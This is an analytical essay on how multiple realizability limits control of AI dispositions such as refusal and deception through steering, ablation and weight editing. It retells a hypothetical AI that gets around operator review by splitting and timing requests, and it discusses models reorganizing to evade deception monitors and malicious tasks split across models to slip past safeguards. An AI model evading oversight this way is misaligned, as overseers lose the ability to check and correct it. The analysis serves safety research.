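# Multiple realizability and the limits of controlling AI behavior by editing internal mechanisms

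## Multiple realizability and the ways of intervening in a neural network

Multiple realizability is the thesis that different physical mechanisms can implement the same kind of state, such as pain or hunger, in different creatures or machines. The philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced the idea to the philosophy of mind in 1967 as an objection to the view that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. It became the central premise of the case against reducing psychology to neuroscience. Jerry Fodor soon extended that case to the other sciences outside physics, and reductionists have been responding to it ever since.

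A version of the same issue now arises for artificial neural networks, because researchers can alter the numbers a model computes as it runs. Some do this to make models safer. They look for the internal representation behind a tendency, such as refusing harmful requests or deceiving users, and try to strengthen or remove it. Such mechanism-level control changes a model's behavior by changing chosen representations, components or weights, whereas more familiar methods reword the prompt or train the model on better answers. If several different mechanisms inside a network can each produce refusal, deception or a misaligned persona (a character at odds with what the developers intended), can anyone control that tendency by editing particular representations?

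### Pain in humans, octopuses and machines

Putnam argued against the identity theory of the 1950s, which held that pain is a brain state in the way that water is H2O, so that anything that is one is also the other. Such an identity is a discovery about the world and need not follow from the meanings of the words. People knew that stoves were hot long before they knew about molecules, yet temperature turned out to be mean molecular kinetic energy. Putnam accepted all of this and dismissed the objection that "pain is a brain state" is unintelligible, but he thought the claim was probably false.

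In *The nature of mental states*, a reprint of the 1967 paper, Putnam (1975) first argued that a brain-state theorist would have to find a single physical-chemical state that occurs in the brain of every organism that is in pain, and never in an organism that is not. The brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of the state (Putnam had no doubt that octopuses feel pain), but the brain of any physically possible creature that cannot feel pain must not be. Natural law must also guarantee that any extraterrestrial able to feel pain would have the state too.

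Putnam allowed that such a state might exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with nearly identical structures, so evolution might conceivably produce the same physical correlate of pain in every species that feels pain. He called this "an ambitious hypothesis". It is even more ambitious because the identity theory covers every psychological state. A single psychological predicate that clearly applies to both a mammal and an octopus, but has a different physical correlate in each, would refute the theory, and Putnam's candidate was "hungry". A defender could save the theory by counting "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as one physical state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc.

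Putnam's argument depends on a prediction about what biology will find. He judged it "overwhelmingly probable" that the physical correlates of hunger differ between mammals and octopuses, but he presented no study of hunger in octopuses.

Instead of the brain-state theory, Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalism holds that a state is a thought, a desire or a pain solely because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever its internal constitution. Putnam modeled such roles on the machine table from computing, which lists the probability of each next state and each output for every combination of internal state and sensory input. The table specifies how the states relate to one another and to inputs and outputs, but not what they are made of, so either neurons or silicon could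 satisfy it. Later writers therefore included androids, robots and Martians full of green slime among the things that could feel pain.

### Types, tokens and realization

To state the argument exactly one needs a distinction between types and tokens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* illustrates it with a line by Gertrude Stein, "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose." In one sense the line has three words, and in another it has ten. The three are types, general sorts of thing, and the ten are tokens, particular instances. When two people have a headache, there are two tokens of one type of pain. A type identity theory equates the type pain with a type of brain event. A token identity theory makes the weaker claim that each particular pain is some particular physical event, and allows the next pain to be an event of a different sort. Putnam's argument bears on the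 type version. (Machine learning uses "token" in an unrelated sense, for the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.)

Realization is the relation between a state defined by its role and the concrete state that fills that role. Suppose that, according to a psychological theory, state S1 leads to state S2 with probability 0.73 given input state S15. In Alexander's brain, state B5 leads to B67 with the same probability given neural stimulus B4, and his other brain states match the rest of the theory in the same way. Alexander's brain then realizes the theory, and B5 realizes S1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, which gives this example, also distinguishes the core realizer, here B5 alone, from the total realizer, which includes the other states that give B5 its place in the pattern. Debates about multiple realizability usually concern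 core realizers. The distinction matters in practice for neural networks because a pattern of numbers that triggers refusal in one model might do nothing in another, where later layers process it differently. Calling something a realizer means that it is enough to produce the disposition or function, given the surrounding system.

A type is multiply realizable, then, if tokens of two or more distinct types could realize its tokens. Putnam's famous passage about octopuses does not itself use the notion, as the same encyclopedia notes; it needs only the weaker claim that pain fails to line up with exactly one physical state. But the argument that philosophers took from it uses realization throughout. In the canonical form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, it has three lines:

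1. At least some mental kinds are multiply realizable by distinct physical kinds.
2. If a mental kind is multiply realizable by distinct physical kinds, it cannot be identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. The second premise follows from the logic of identity. If having a mass of one kilogram is the same property as having a mass of 2.2 pounds, nothing can have one without the other. Likewise, if pain were the firing of C-fibers (a kind of nerve fiber that serves as the stock example), pain without C-fiber firing would be impossible. Suppose Alexander's pains come from C-fibers and Madeleine's come from some other kind of fiber. Then each has pain without the other's kind of firing, so neither kind is necessary for pain, and pain cannot be identical to either.

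The identity fails if Madeleine's case is even possible, whether or not she exists. Philosophers therefore distinguish multiple realizability, which concerns what could happen, from multiple realization, which concerns what does happen. Thought experiments can support a claim of multiple realizability, but a claim of multiple realization needs evidence about real systems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates both with memory. Humans remember using the hippocampus and bees using structures called mushroom bodies, whereas memory in an implanted silicon chip is so far only a possibility. The same distinction applies to neural networks. Hardly anyone would deny that some network could refuse requests by a mechanism unlike the one in a given model, but it takes experiments to find out whether that model also contains a second mechanism.

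The same state may also have different realizers in systems more alike than humans and octopuses. Some antireductionists have argued that one brain can realize the same state differently at different times, as it develops or recovers from damage, or even at a single moment. Paterson (2021), in *Dispositions and Token Identity*, argues that a single token disposition can have several realizers, so retreating from type identity to token identity does not avoid the problem. A network with two mechanisms, each able to produce the same refusal, would be an example.

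### What a disposition is, and when it matters for safety

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Philosophers specify it by a stimulus condition and a manifestation, which for the fragility of a glass are roughly being struck and breaking. The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. A glass can therefore be fragile even if nothing ever strikes it.

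A glass in thick packing material is a problem for the simple analysis, because it would not break if struck, yet many philosophers hold that it is still fragile. On their view, the packing masks the disposition without removing it. Others reply that the wrapped glass has a different disposition, to break when struck without the packing. Similarly, an intervention that stops a model's behavior might have removed the tendency or might have only masked it.

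David Lewis proposed a more elaborate analysis, in which an object has a disposition because it has some intrinsic property that would, together with the stimulus, cause the manifestation. Philosophers call that property a realizer of the disposition. The realizer of a wine glass's fragility is a certain molecular structure. A china cup is also fragile but has a different structure, so even fragility looks multiply realizable.

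A language model's disposition to refuse has harmful requests as its stimulus condition and declining to help as its manifestation. That description includes no layers, neurons or numbers. In this respect refusal is like a mousetrap, which counts as one because it catches mice, whether with a spring or with glue.

Defining deception takes a little more care, because a model that outputs a falsehood out of ignorance may produce the same sentence as one that outputs it while computing the right answer. Putnam made a similar point about pain. Two animals whose motor nerves have all been cut both show no behavior, but if only one has intact pain fibers, only that one is in pain. He concluded that pain is not just a disposition to outward behavior. A definition of deception must likewise mention internal states. Something in the system must track the truth, and something must lead it to produce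 a false belief in someone else. But the definition identifies these states by their causes and effects, so it leaves open how the network implements them.

A disposition is safety-relevant if its presence or absence can lead to harm. A model with no disposition to refuse may help someone build a weapon, and a model disposed to deceive may cause direct damage and also keep its developers from noticing that anything has gone wrong. Developers care about dispositions as well as past outputs because they can test a model on only finitely many prompts before releasing it into situations they never tried. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, treats this concern as central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended. Zare argues that approved outputs are not enough because different internal organizations can produce the same output, so developers also need evidence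 that the underlying dispositions stay stable when circumstances and incentives change.

### What there is to intervene on

Today's chatbots run on transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Training sets a transformer's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes any input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every prompt.

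At each position in the text, the model keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, that passes up through the layers. This is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, write the process as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling, with h₀ for the vector that encodes the input, the stream after layer ℓ is

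h_ℓ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ),

where a is the output of a layer's attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and m is the output of its multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position separately. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can ask what each component put in, and can take it out again.

A vector of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction is a line in that space, and researchers often take one to stand for a concept. If a direction stands for "harmful request", then the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the model represents the request as harmful. Researchers use directions rather than single neurons partly because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues consider the idea that concepts correspond to directions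 a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples in which a concept has a curved or otherwise more complicated shape.

They use the broader term "feature" for a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects behavior connected with that concept. They caution that a direction that turns refusal on and off may be only one of several representations of refusal in the model, and that finding it does not rule out the others.

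A circuit is a larger unit, a subset of the network's parts and the connections between them that reproduces a given behavior. The standard example is the induction circuit, which lets a model predict C after the sequence A B C A B. In a small two-layer transformer, one attention head copies information about each item to the position after it, so the position of C also contains information about B. A second head, in the next layer, attends from the latest B to the position with that information, and raises the probability of C as the next output. Circuits found in practice are seldom this complete. According to the survey, they typically account for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behavior they are meant to explain.

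### Steering, ablation, patching and editing

Researchers must find a direction before they can intervene on it. For refusal, they usually take the average activation over prompts the model should refuse and subtract the average over harmless prompts. Residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. If the average is (4, 5) for the prompts the model should refuse and (1, 1) for the harmless ones, the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives the unit direction r = (0.6, 0.8).

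Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the activation x while the model runs:

x' = x + αr

The number α sets the strength of the steering. If x = (3, 1) and α = 5, then x' = (3, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 5). The extent of an activation along r is its dot product with r, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Steering raises this value by exactly α, from 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 to 6 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.6. A negative α lowers it.

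Ablation in general means removing a component, feature or direction and observing what changes. For a unit direction r the formula is

x' = x − (x·r)r

With the same x, this gives (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08). The dot product of the new vector with r is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so the activation has no component left along r. The effect on any other direction depends on its angle to r. Along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r, the activation measures 1.8 both before and after the ablation. Along (1, 0), which is not perpendicular to r, it drops from 3 to 1.44. The ablation would therefore leave a second representation of refusal intact if it were perpendicular to r, but would damage an unrelated concept whose direction was not perpendicular to r.

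If adding r makes a model refuse harmless requests, then r is sufficient for refusal in that setting. If deleting r stops the model from refusing harmful requests, then r was necessary. Multiple realizability means that several mechanisms may each be sufficient and none necessary, so a direction could pass the steering test and fail the ablation test. However, refusal that persists after ablation may mean that there is a second realizer or only that r was a poor estimate of the first, and a steering vector can work through pathways that the model does not ordinarily use. For these reasons, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies both formulas to refusal, treats them as tests of whether a direction is relevant, not as proof that the model ordinarily uses it to refuse.

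Activation patching replaces the activations of chosen components with reference values, usually ones recorded while the model processed a different input, and measures how much the output changes. If a model refuses one request and complies with another, a researcher can copy a single layer's activations from the first run into the second and check whether the model now refuses the second request.

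Weight editing changes the trained weights, often in components where researchers have used patching to locate a piece of knowledge. An edit stays in the model and any later copies of it, whereas steering, ablation and patching of activations last only while someone keeps applying them.

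## The case that multiple realizability limits mechanism-level control

Steering, ablation and weight editing all act on particular directions or components, so they can control a disposition only as far as it depends on those parts. On the most pessimistic view of these methods, it often depends on them too little, because other mechanisms can produce the same disposition. The philosophers who developed the idea of multiple realizability were not thinking about editing networks, so a case based on their work has to combine an argument about scientific laws with a claim about individual brains, and then with a forecast about AI.

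### Why a list of realizers is not a kind

Putnam had argued against equating pain with a brain state. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, asked what it would take to reduce a whole science, such as psychology or economics, to physics. The standard account of reduction began with a law of the higher-level science:

S₁x → S₂x

This says that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. To reduce it, one needs a physical law, P₁x → P₂x, and two "bridge laws" that connect the vocabularies of the two sciences:

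S₁x ⇄ P₁x and S₂x ⇄ P₂x

The higher-level law then follows from the physical one. But this derivation requires every kind in a law of psychology to match a kind in a law of physics. Because bridge laws are laws, the match must hold in every case that is possible under the laws of nature, including cases that never occur.

Fodor's example was Gresham's law in economics, roughly that bad money drives out good. He granted that every monetary exchange is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills, and some signing a check. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", and it would also have to cover currencies nobody has invented yet. If some physical kind did match these exchanges, Fodor wrote, that would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

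A reductionist might simply accept the long description and write the bridge statement with "or" (∨) between the realizers:

Sx ⇄ P₁x ∨ P₂x ∨ … ∨ Pₙx

Fodor agreed that such a statement could be true but denied that it was a law. Laws relate natural kinds, and not every property picks one out. Things are often moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about such events. Joining two natural kinds with "or" does not produce another natural kind either. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis and a law that friction causes heat, but it is not a law that sunlight or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat.

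This step is less secure than the examples make it look. Fodor identified natural kinds as the kinds that appear in laws, and admitted that this explains one unclear notion with another. A critic who allows disjunctive laws must give up that account of kinds, and Fodor's only reply was that he did not know what could replace it.

Multiple realizability still allows explanation by mechanism. Each realizer P₁, P₂ and so on can have its own law connecting it to its own effects, and Fodor thought the point of reduction was to find such mechanisms. But no single generalization covers them all. Suppose S is a disposition to refuse harmful requests and the P's are different mechanisms that realize it in language models. An experiment that ablates P₁ supports a generalization about P₁. By itself, it gives no reason to expect that ablating P₂ will have the same result, or that ablating P₁ will stop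 refusal in models that also have P₂.

Fodor's argument does not by itself establish a limit on control. A disjunction of mechanisms that is useless as a law might still be useful as a checklist. If a model had exactly three mechanisms for refusal and a researcher knew all three, the researcher could edit each one, whether or not they formed a natural kind. Control is limited only if the list is too long to work through or nobody can tell when it is complete.

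### Several realizers in one brain

Wampum and octopuses illustrate differences between systems, but someone editing a model works on one system at a time. Fodor did mention variation within a system, since he thought that different neurological structures might serve the same psychological function "across times or across organisms", and he cited the psychologist Karl Lashley as holding a similar view. Later antireductionists put more emphasis on variation within a system.

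According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ned Block argued in 1978 that if psychologists narrowed their kinds until each matched one neural kind, they would lose most of the generalizations they wanted to state. Endicott (1993), in *Species-Specific Properties and More Narrow Reductive Strategies*, supported this with evidence about the human brain. Language usually depends on the left hemisphere, but some adults, and children until about age five, use both. After brain damage, a function can move to a different area in the same person's brain.

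Endicott argued against local reduction, which would identify pain with one mechanism in humans and another in dogs. If the mechanism differs from one human to another, the reductionist has to narrow the type from human pain to Sally's pain. If Sally's brain changes, the type must narrow again, to Sally's pain at 2 a.m. on April 27, 1991. That pain can't have a second realizer because it happens only once. But this makes it a token, so the type identity theory has become the token theory it was supposed to improve on.

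The same regress would be a problem for engineers, because an edit is useful only if it also works on later prompts. If researchers can identify a mechanism only as "whatever produced this refusal to this prompt", they have explained one refusal but found nothing they can edit to change the model's later responses.

However, Endicott's evidence does not show that pain has different realizers at different times in the same uninjured adult. The philosopher David Armstrong had called it "truly bizarre" to suppose that the physiology of pain changes from occasion to occasion. Endicott answered that the data on individual differences show that it does, but those data mostly concern differences between people and changes during development or after injury.

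Terence Horgan made the boldest suggestion in 1993, writing that "multiple realizability might well begin at home". He meant that a belief or desire might have several possible neural realizers in one person, even given the structure of that person's nervous system at a single moment. This case is the closest philosophical counterpart to a trained network with fixed weights. Horgan stressed that nobody yet knew whether his suggestion was true.

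### Substrate-flexible risk

In *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities*, a four-part sequence of forum posts, Farr and colleagues (2025) use these ideas to make an argument about AI safety. They mainly criticize mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute. They see it as the clearest example of a "causal–mechanistic paradigm", in which researchers break an AI system into smaller causal parts and use them to explain precisely what the system does.

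According to Farr and colleagues, this paradigm makes two assumptions. The first, "fixity of structure," is that as AI systems become more capable, their structural properties will remain stable enough for researchers to keep finding them with today's techniques. The second, "reliability of extrapolation," is that researchers can use those properties to make reliable claims about safety. If both hold, developers could design models without the dangerous properties or intervene on those properties in existing models.

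Their evidence against the second assumption includes the conclusion by Bailey and colleagues (2024) that networks can represent a concept or carry out a behavior with many different activation patterns, and the Hydra effect, in which other layers partly compensate when researchers remove one. They call the combined phenomenon the multiple realizability of neural computations.

They infer from it a threat called "substrate-flexible risk". They provisionally define a substrate as the programmable environment in which a system runs, and illustrate this with the neuroscientist David Marr's example of a cash register. The register's task is addition. It works in base 10 and uses gears, but it could use binary or a chip instead. The number system and the gears belong to the substrate. A risk is substrate-flexible if the danger stays the same when the substrate changes, so that knowledge of the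 old mechanisms no longer helps.

Some of their scenarios need only modest changes. Suppose researchers have built good detectors for goals represented inside a model, and a company then gives the model external memory and tools. Part of what guides the system may now be in a file that the detectors don't cover. A new architecture may also require new research methods. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, performs a computation mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of the transformer's attention, yet researchers still had to adapt their methods to use them on it.

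In 1996, Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip that could tell two audio tones apart. The circuit needed some parts that weren't connected to the path from input to output, because they affected neighboring parts through electromagnetic coupling. An engineer working from the wiring diagram would have thought these parts were unnecessary.

In more speculative scenarios, AI systems design architectures that people barely understand, or modify themselves. A harmful process might also be spread over several systems. Jones and colleagues (2024) obtained vulnerable code by giving the difficult but harmless subtasks to a strong model with good safeguards and the easy, malicious ones to a weaker model, without breaking either model's safeguards.

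Farr and colleagues do not number their premises, but the argument comes to something like this:

1. To control a disposition at the level of mechanisms, researchers must find the structural properties that produce it and act on them.
2. This control lasts only while researchers can still find those properties and use them to predict behavior.
3. One disposition can have many realizers, both within a network and across substrates.
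4. As AI advances, its designers and eventually AI systems themselves will change substrates more freely, because competition rewards capability more than intelligibility.
5. So the properties that researchers know how to find will become a worse and worse guide to behavior.
6. So mechanism-level control will not be enough to make advanced systems safe.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third has some experimental support in current networks. The fourth is a forecast. In an earlier proposal on Manifund, a research funding site, Farr described the arguments as "mostly conceptual at the moment".

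Even if the forecast is right, step 5 follows only if substrates change faster than researchers can adapt. The Mamba case supports either side, since the old tools failed at first but worked after some changes. Farr and colleagues propose using AI to transfer insights between substrates as quickly as the substrates change, which would make little sense if intervening on mechanisms were hopeless. Their argument is strongest against a fixed set of detectors and edits that developers keep trusting after the system around it has changed.

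### Deception by another route

One scenario that proponents use comes from *Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023), which argues that deceptiveness is not a simple property of individual thoughts. If deceiving the operators would advance an AI's objectives, that is a fact about the world, and an AI that is generally good at discovering and exploiting facts may discover this one in many different ways.

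Soares tells a deliberately detailed story to show how. An AI sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory, where human operators review the longer ones before starting work. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it now has internal mechanisms that shut down any reasoning about how to avoid review. The AI can work out only that long instructions lead to long delays, and its attempts to find out why keep stalling. A general routine for stalled problems then translates the situation into an abstract graph, with nodes for the operators and weights for how carefully each one checks. A brute-force search of the graph produces a plan to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen much smaller requests first.

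No single step in this process is deceptive. The mechanisms that block deceptive thoughts have never operated on graphs, and extending them to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or solve routing problems. Direct reasoning about the reviewers and the search through the graph are two realizers of the same behavior. Both rely on the general ability to recast a problem and solve it in the new form, but a developer who removed that ability would cripple the AI.

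Soares also argues that developers may find it easy to train deception out of an immature system because it can deceive only in the obvious way. This success is little evidence of what will happen once the system has more abstract routes to deception. He does not think the problem is impossible. Developers could ensure that deception would not serve any of the AI's objectives, or they could understand its reasoning well enough to notice when harmless patterns begin to combine in a harmful way. The second option is also a kind of mechanism-level control, but it is far more demanding than blocking a direction.

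Soares calls the story unlikely and too specific, and says that real systems would have some other weakness of the same general sort. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, wondered why the AI's nearest unblocked strategy would be a graph search rather than something more mundane. Soares conceded the question was fair. He also assumes that the AI has objectives that deception would serve, so the story gives no reason to expect deception from a system without them. It is also debatable whether the final plan is deceptive. The graph represents how closely the operators check, and the plan gets around the checking, but nothing in it has to represent what the operators believe.

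Farr and colleagues apply Soares's story to interpretability. They suggest that if researchers find and block the circuits associated with deception, the model will have an incentive to reorganize so that its monitors no longer react. The model can reorganize only if some process changes it. If developers keep training it while penalizing whatever a monitor detects, training may well favor computations that the monitor misses. Ablating a circuit in a finished model puts no such pressure on its weights, but the model could still reach the same result by a route it already has, as in Soares's story, where the weights need not change.

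### Five ways to have several realizers

These arguments run together several situations that have different consequences for someone who wants to edit a model.

- Realizers can differ across architectures. A transformer and some later kind of network might both refuse harmful requests by unrelated means, much as Putnam supposed that humans and octopuses have different physical states when hungry. Researchers would need new tools for the new architecture, but their edits to the transformer would work as well as before.
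- They can differ across training runs. Two networks with the same architecture might learn different mechanisms because they started from different random weights or saw different data. Researchers would have to repeat the search for each model and could not copy an edit from one to another.
- They can differ across contexts in one model. With the same weights, one mechanism might produce refusals to questions about weapons and another refusals to requests for malicious code. An edit that worked perfectly on the first set of prompts could fail on the second.
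- They can operate in parallel at one moment. Two mechanisms, each enough for refusal, might both be active on the same prompt. Removing either would then change nothing, and a researcher who tested them separately might conclude that neither mattered.
- They can replace one another over time under further training. A model that has lost one mechanism might acquire a different one, much as a patient's brain can move a function after an injury, so an edit that worked at first might not last.

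Multiple realizability limits what an edit can do to a finished model in its present state only if that model produces the same behavior through different mechanisms in different contexts, or through several mechanisms in parallel. Evidence about other architectures or training runs helps show how much work researchers must repeat. It also shows that a second mechanism is possible in a particular model, but it is weak evidence that one exists. The octopus example therefore does little to support the claim that a given network will resist editing.

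### Inducing and preventing a behavior

When a model does contain several realizers of a behavior, causing the behavior is easier than preventing it. A researcher can cause it by activating one sufficient realizer, but preventing it requires disabling every realizer that could operate in the conditions that matter.

Take a disposition with three realizers made from four components. Components a and b together are enough to produce it, as are b and c together, and d is enough alone:

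{a, b}, {b, c}, {d}

Each realizer needs all its parts, so removing one part disables it. To stop the behavior, one must therefore remove at least one component from every set. Component d has to go, because it is the only member of its set. That leaves {a, b} and {b, c}. Removing b disables both, and if b stays, then a and c must both go. The smallest sets of removals that work, in the sense that nothing in them can be spared, are

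{b, d} and {a, c, d}.

Component d alone can induce the behavior, so a steering experiment on d would succeed, and the researcher might conclude that d controls the disposition. But ablating d would leave the behavior in place, because {a, b} and {b, c} can each still produce it. No single ablation stops the behavior, and of the six possible pairs, only removing b and d does. Someone who removed components one at a time would find that none of the four was necessary, although together they make up the whole mechanism.

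If all three realizers also require a component e, the sets become {a, b, e}, {b, c, e} and {d, e}, and removing e alone is enough to prevent the disposition. Multiple realization therefore does not always make control difficult. The number of edits needed depends on how much the realizers overlap, so a disposition with a hundred realizers that all share one component is easier to prevent than a disposition with two realizers that share none. But e might also be necessary for things the developer wants to keep, as in Soares's story.

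The example assumes that the researcher knows every realizer. Suppose instead that there are five, with no overlap, and that the researcher has a 0.9 probability of finding each one, independently of the others. The probability of finding all five is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

which leaves a 41 percent chance of missing at least one. The probability of finding at least one, which is all that inducing the behavior requires, is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 0.99999. To have a 90 percent chance of finding all five, the researcher would need to find each with a probability of about 0.98.

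Independence is a strong assumption here. If a method tends to find either all the realizers or none, the chance of finding all five could be as high as 0.9. If it never misses more than one realizer at a time, the chance falls to 0.5. A missed realizer may also be weak or seldom active, and missing it would then do less harm than the calculation suggests.

The asymmetry can also help developers, because redundancy makes good dispositions harder to remove as well as bad ones. When developers want a model to keep its disposition to refuse, an attacker trying to edit it out has the harder task. If refusal has several independent realizers, the attacker must find and disable all of them.

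### How far the argument reaches

Training does not require anyone to find the realizers. When developers penalize a harmful output, training adjusts the weights that contributed to it, whether or not anyone knows what those weights do. In the example above, if the training prompts activated {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}, training could weaken all three.

But suppose that d is active only in long tasks where the model works unsupervised, and the developers train on short conversations. Then d contributes nothing to the outputs they penalize, so training may leave it intact. A trainer can miss a realizer by choosing too narrow a set of prompts, just as an editor can by searching too few components. Soares also aimed his argument at training, in reply to researchers who thought that penalizing deception had a decent chance of working. Multiple realizability therefore gives developers no general reason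 to prefer training to editing, though training has the practical advantage that it can act on mechanisms nobody has identified.

Developers may also be able to influence how many realizers a model acquires. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) introduced a training method that isolates dangerous knowledge in particular modules of a language model, which developers can then switch on or off. If the isolation is good enough, the module serves as component e, and developers can switch it off instead of searching for scattered mechanisms. The method suits a body of knowledge better than it would suit deception, at least if Soares is right that deception can arise from general abilities the model needs for everything else.

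The other doubt about the argument is whether it can move from possible realizers to actual ones. A merely possible realizer is enough to refute an identity, but control of a model has to hold only for that model, in the conditions it will meet. Thought experiments that refute the identity theory are therefore almost no evidence against a claim to have controlled a particular model. Fodor himself said that whether reduction succeeds is ultimately an empirical question, and he allowed that the reductionist could turn out to be right.

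A developer who has ablated a direction linked to deception must still test whether the model deceives, in settings as varied as those it will meet in use, because another mechanism could produce the same behavior. If the model does not deceive in those tests, there may be no such mechanism, or there may be one that the tests did not activate. The more harm a single failure could do, the more important it is to find out which is true.

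## The reductionist replies

In response to the argument from multiple realizability, some reductionists accept that a mental kind can have many realizers but deny that this prevents reduction. Others deny that there are as many realizers as Putnam and Fodor supposed. Either reply could support a more hopeful view of mechanism-level control, in which a disposition has few realizers inside one model, or realizers similar enough for one edit to reach them all. But these philosophers were defending identities and laws, and some of their best replies offer little help in stopping a model from doing something.

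### Reduction one system at a time

David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969, in a review of the book that first published Putnam's paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared the dispute to three claims about a lottery: there is only one winning number, the winning number is 03, and the winning number is 61. The claims contradict one another unless they mean that there is one winning number per week, and that 03 won this week and 61 last week. "Pain has only one physical realizer" needs a similar qualification. If it means one per type of nervous system, pain can be C-fiber firing in humans and something else in mollusks.

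Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, later set out the argument behind such identities. Everyday psychology gives pain a causal role, consisting of its typical causes and effects, and science discovers which physical state occupies that role:

pain = the state that occupies the pain role
physical state P = the state that occupies the pain role
therefore pain = P

If different states occupy the role in different kinds of creature, the conclusion holds only within a kind K and becomes "pain-in-K = P". Lewis pointed out that this still equates one type with another, since many members of K can be in state P at many times. He therefore thought that philosophers who had retreated to identities between particular events had not needed to.

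Jaegwon Kim gave the idea the form of a law. For each type of structure S, a local reduction states that

Sx → (Mx ⇄ Px),

with a different P for each S. Among things with structure S, in other words, those in physical state P are exactly the ones in mental state M. Kim agreed that multiple realizability rules out reducing psychology in general, across all structures. But he held that local reductions are normal in science and sufficient for any reasonable purpose.

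Reductionists usually cite temperature. In a gas, temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where a lattice restricts the molecules to vibrating, it is their mean maximal kinetic energy. In a plasma it is something different, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Yet the reduction of thermodynamics to statistical mechanics is a standard textbook example. The philosopher Nick Zangwill objected that the temperature example is irrelevant to the mind, but it does at least show that a property with several realizers can be part of a successful reduction.

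Critics of local reduction complain that it gives up generalizations that hold across species. Elliott Sober answered that scientists seek depth as well as breadth and that no objective rule ranks one above the other. The loss may matter less to an engineer. If S is a single model with a single set of weights, a law restricted to S covers everything the engineer is responsible for, though the engineer will have to repeat the work for the next model.

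The restriction does not help if realizers vary within the model. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionists compare "pain" to "jade", which seemed to name one mineral until scientists discovered that it covered two, jadeite and nephrite. If a laboratory measured a thousand pieces of jade that all happened to be jadeite, it would learn nothing about nephrite, even though its report would be about "jade". Similarly, if a model has two refusal mechanisms, a team that tests an edit only on prompts that trigger one of them learns nothing about how the edit affects the other, and may not realize this.

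In his abstract of the 1969 review, in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, Lewis allows that mental terms may denote different brain states in different species "or even different individuals", so he did not assume one realizer per species. If the realizers vary with the prompt, the engineer has to narrow S further, to something like "this model, when the request concerns weapons". The narrower law is still usable if there are not too many such contexts and the engineer can tell which one a prompt belongs to. Endicott's regress toward a single pain at 2 a.m. is a problem only if nearly every prompt has its own mechanism.

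Lewis also warned against counting realizers too freely. In his example, two calculators have the same design. When either adds a column of numbers, it stores the carried amount in a register selected by a switch. One machine's switch selects register A, and the other's selects register B. Lewis argued that the same state plays the role of carrying a number in both machines. On his account, it is a state of whichever register the switch selects.

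A network that sends different prompts through different components might also be described as one mechanism with a switch. Lewis's redescription preserves the identity, but it doesn't reduce the work of preventing the behavior. Clearing register A prevents carrying only while the switch points to A, so an engineer must first discover the switch and then either disable it or clear both registers.

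### Coarse minds and finely sorted brains

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that much of the appearance of multiple realization comes from sorting mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Philosophers put a human state and an octopus state in the same mental type because their inputs and outputs are loosely similar, but put the corresponding brain states in different types because of small physical differences. Bechtel and Mundale held that mental and neural types match across species when both are sorted at the same level of detail. They drew their evidence from the neuroscience of vision, in which researchers had used knowledge of brain areas to work out which separate functions make up seeing.

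We could make the same mistake with a network by counting every refusal as the same behavior and every distinct set of activations as a different realizer. Almost every prompt would then have its own realizer of refusal. But different activations can share the value that matters to later layers. For example, the activations (3, 1) and (−1, 4) both measure 2.6 along r = (0.6, 0.8), the direction used earlier to illustrate ablation, since 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 and −0.6 + 3.2 = 2.6. If later layers respond only to that value, the two activations are effectively one realizer, and ablating r sets the value to zero in both.

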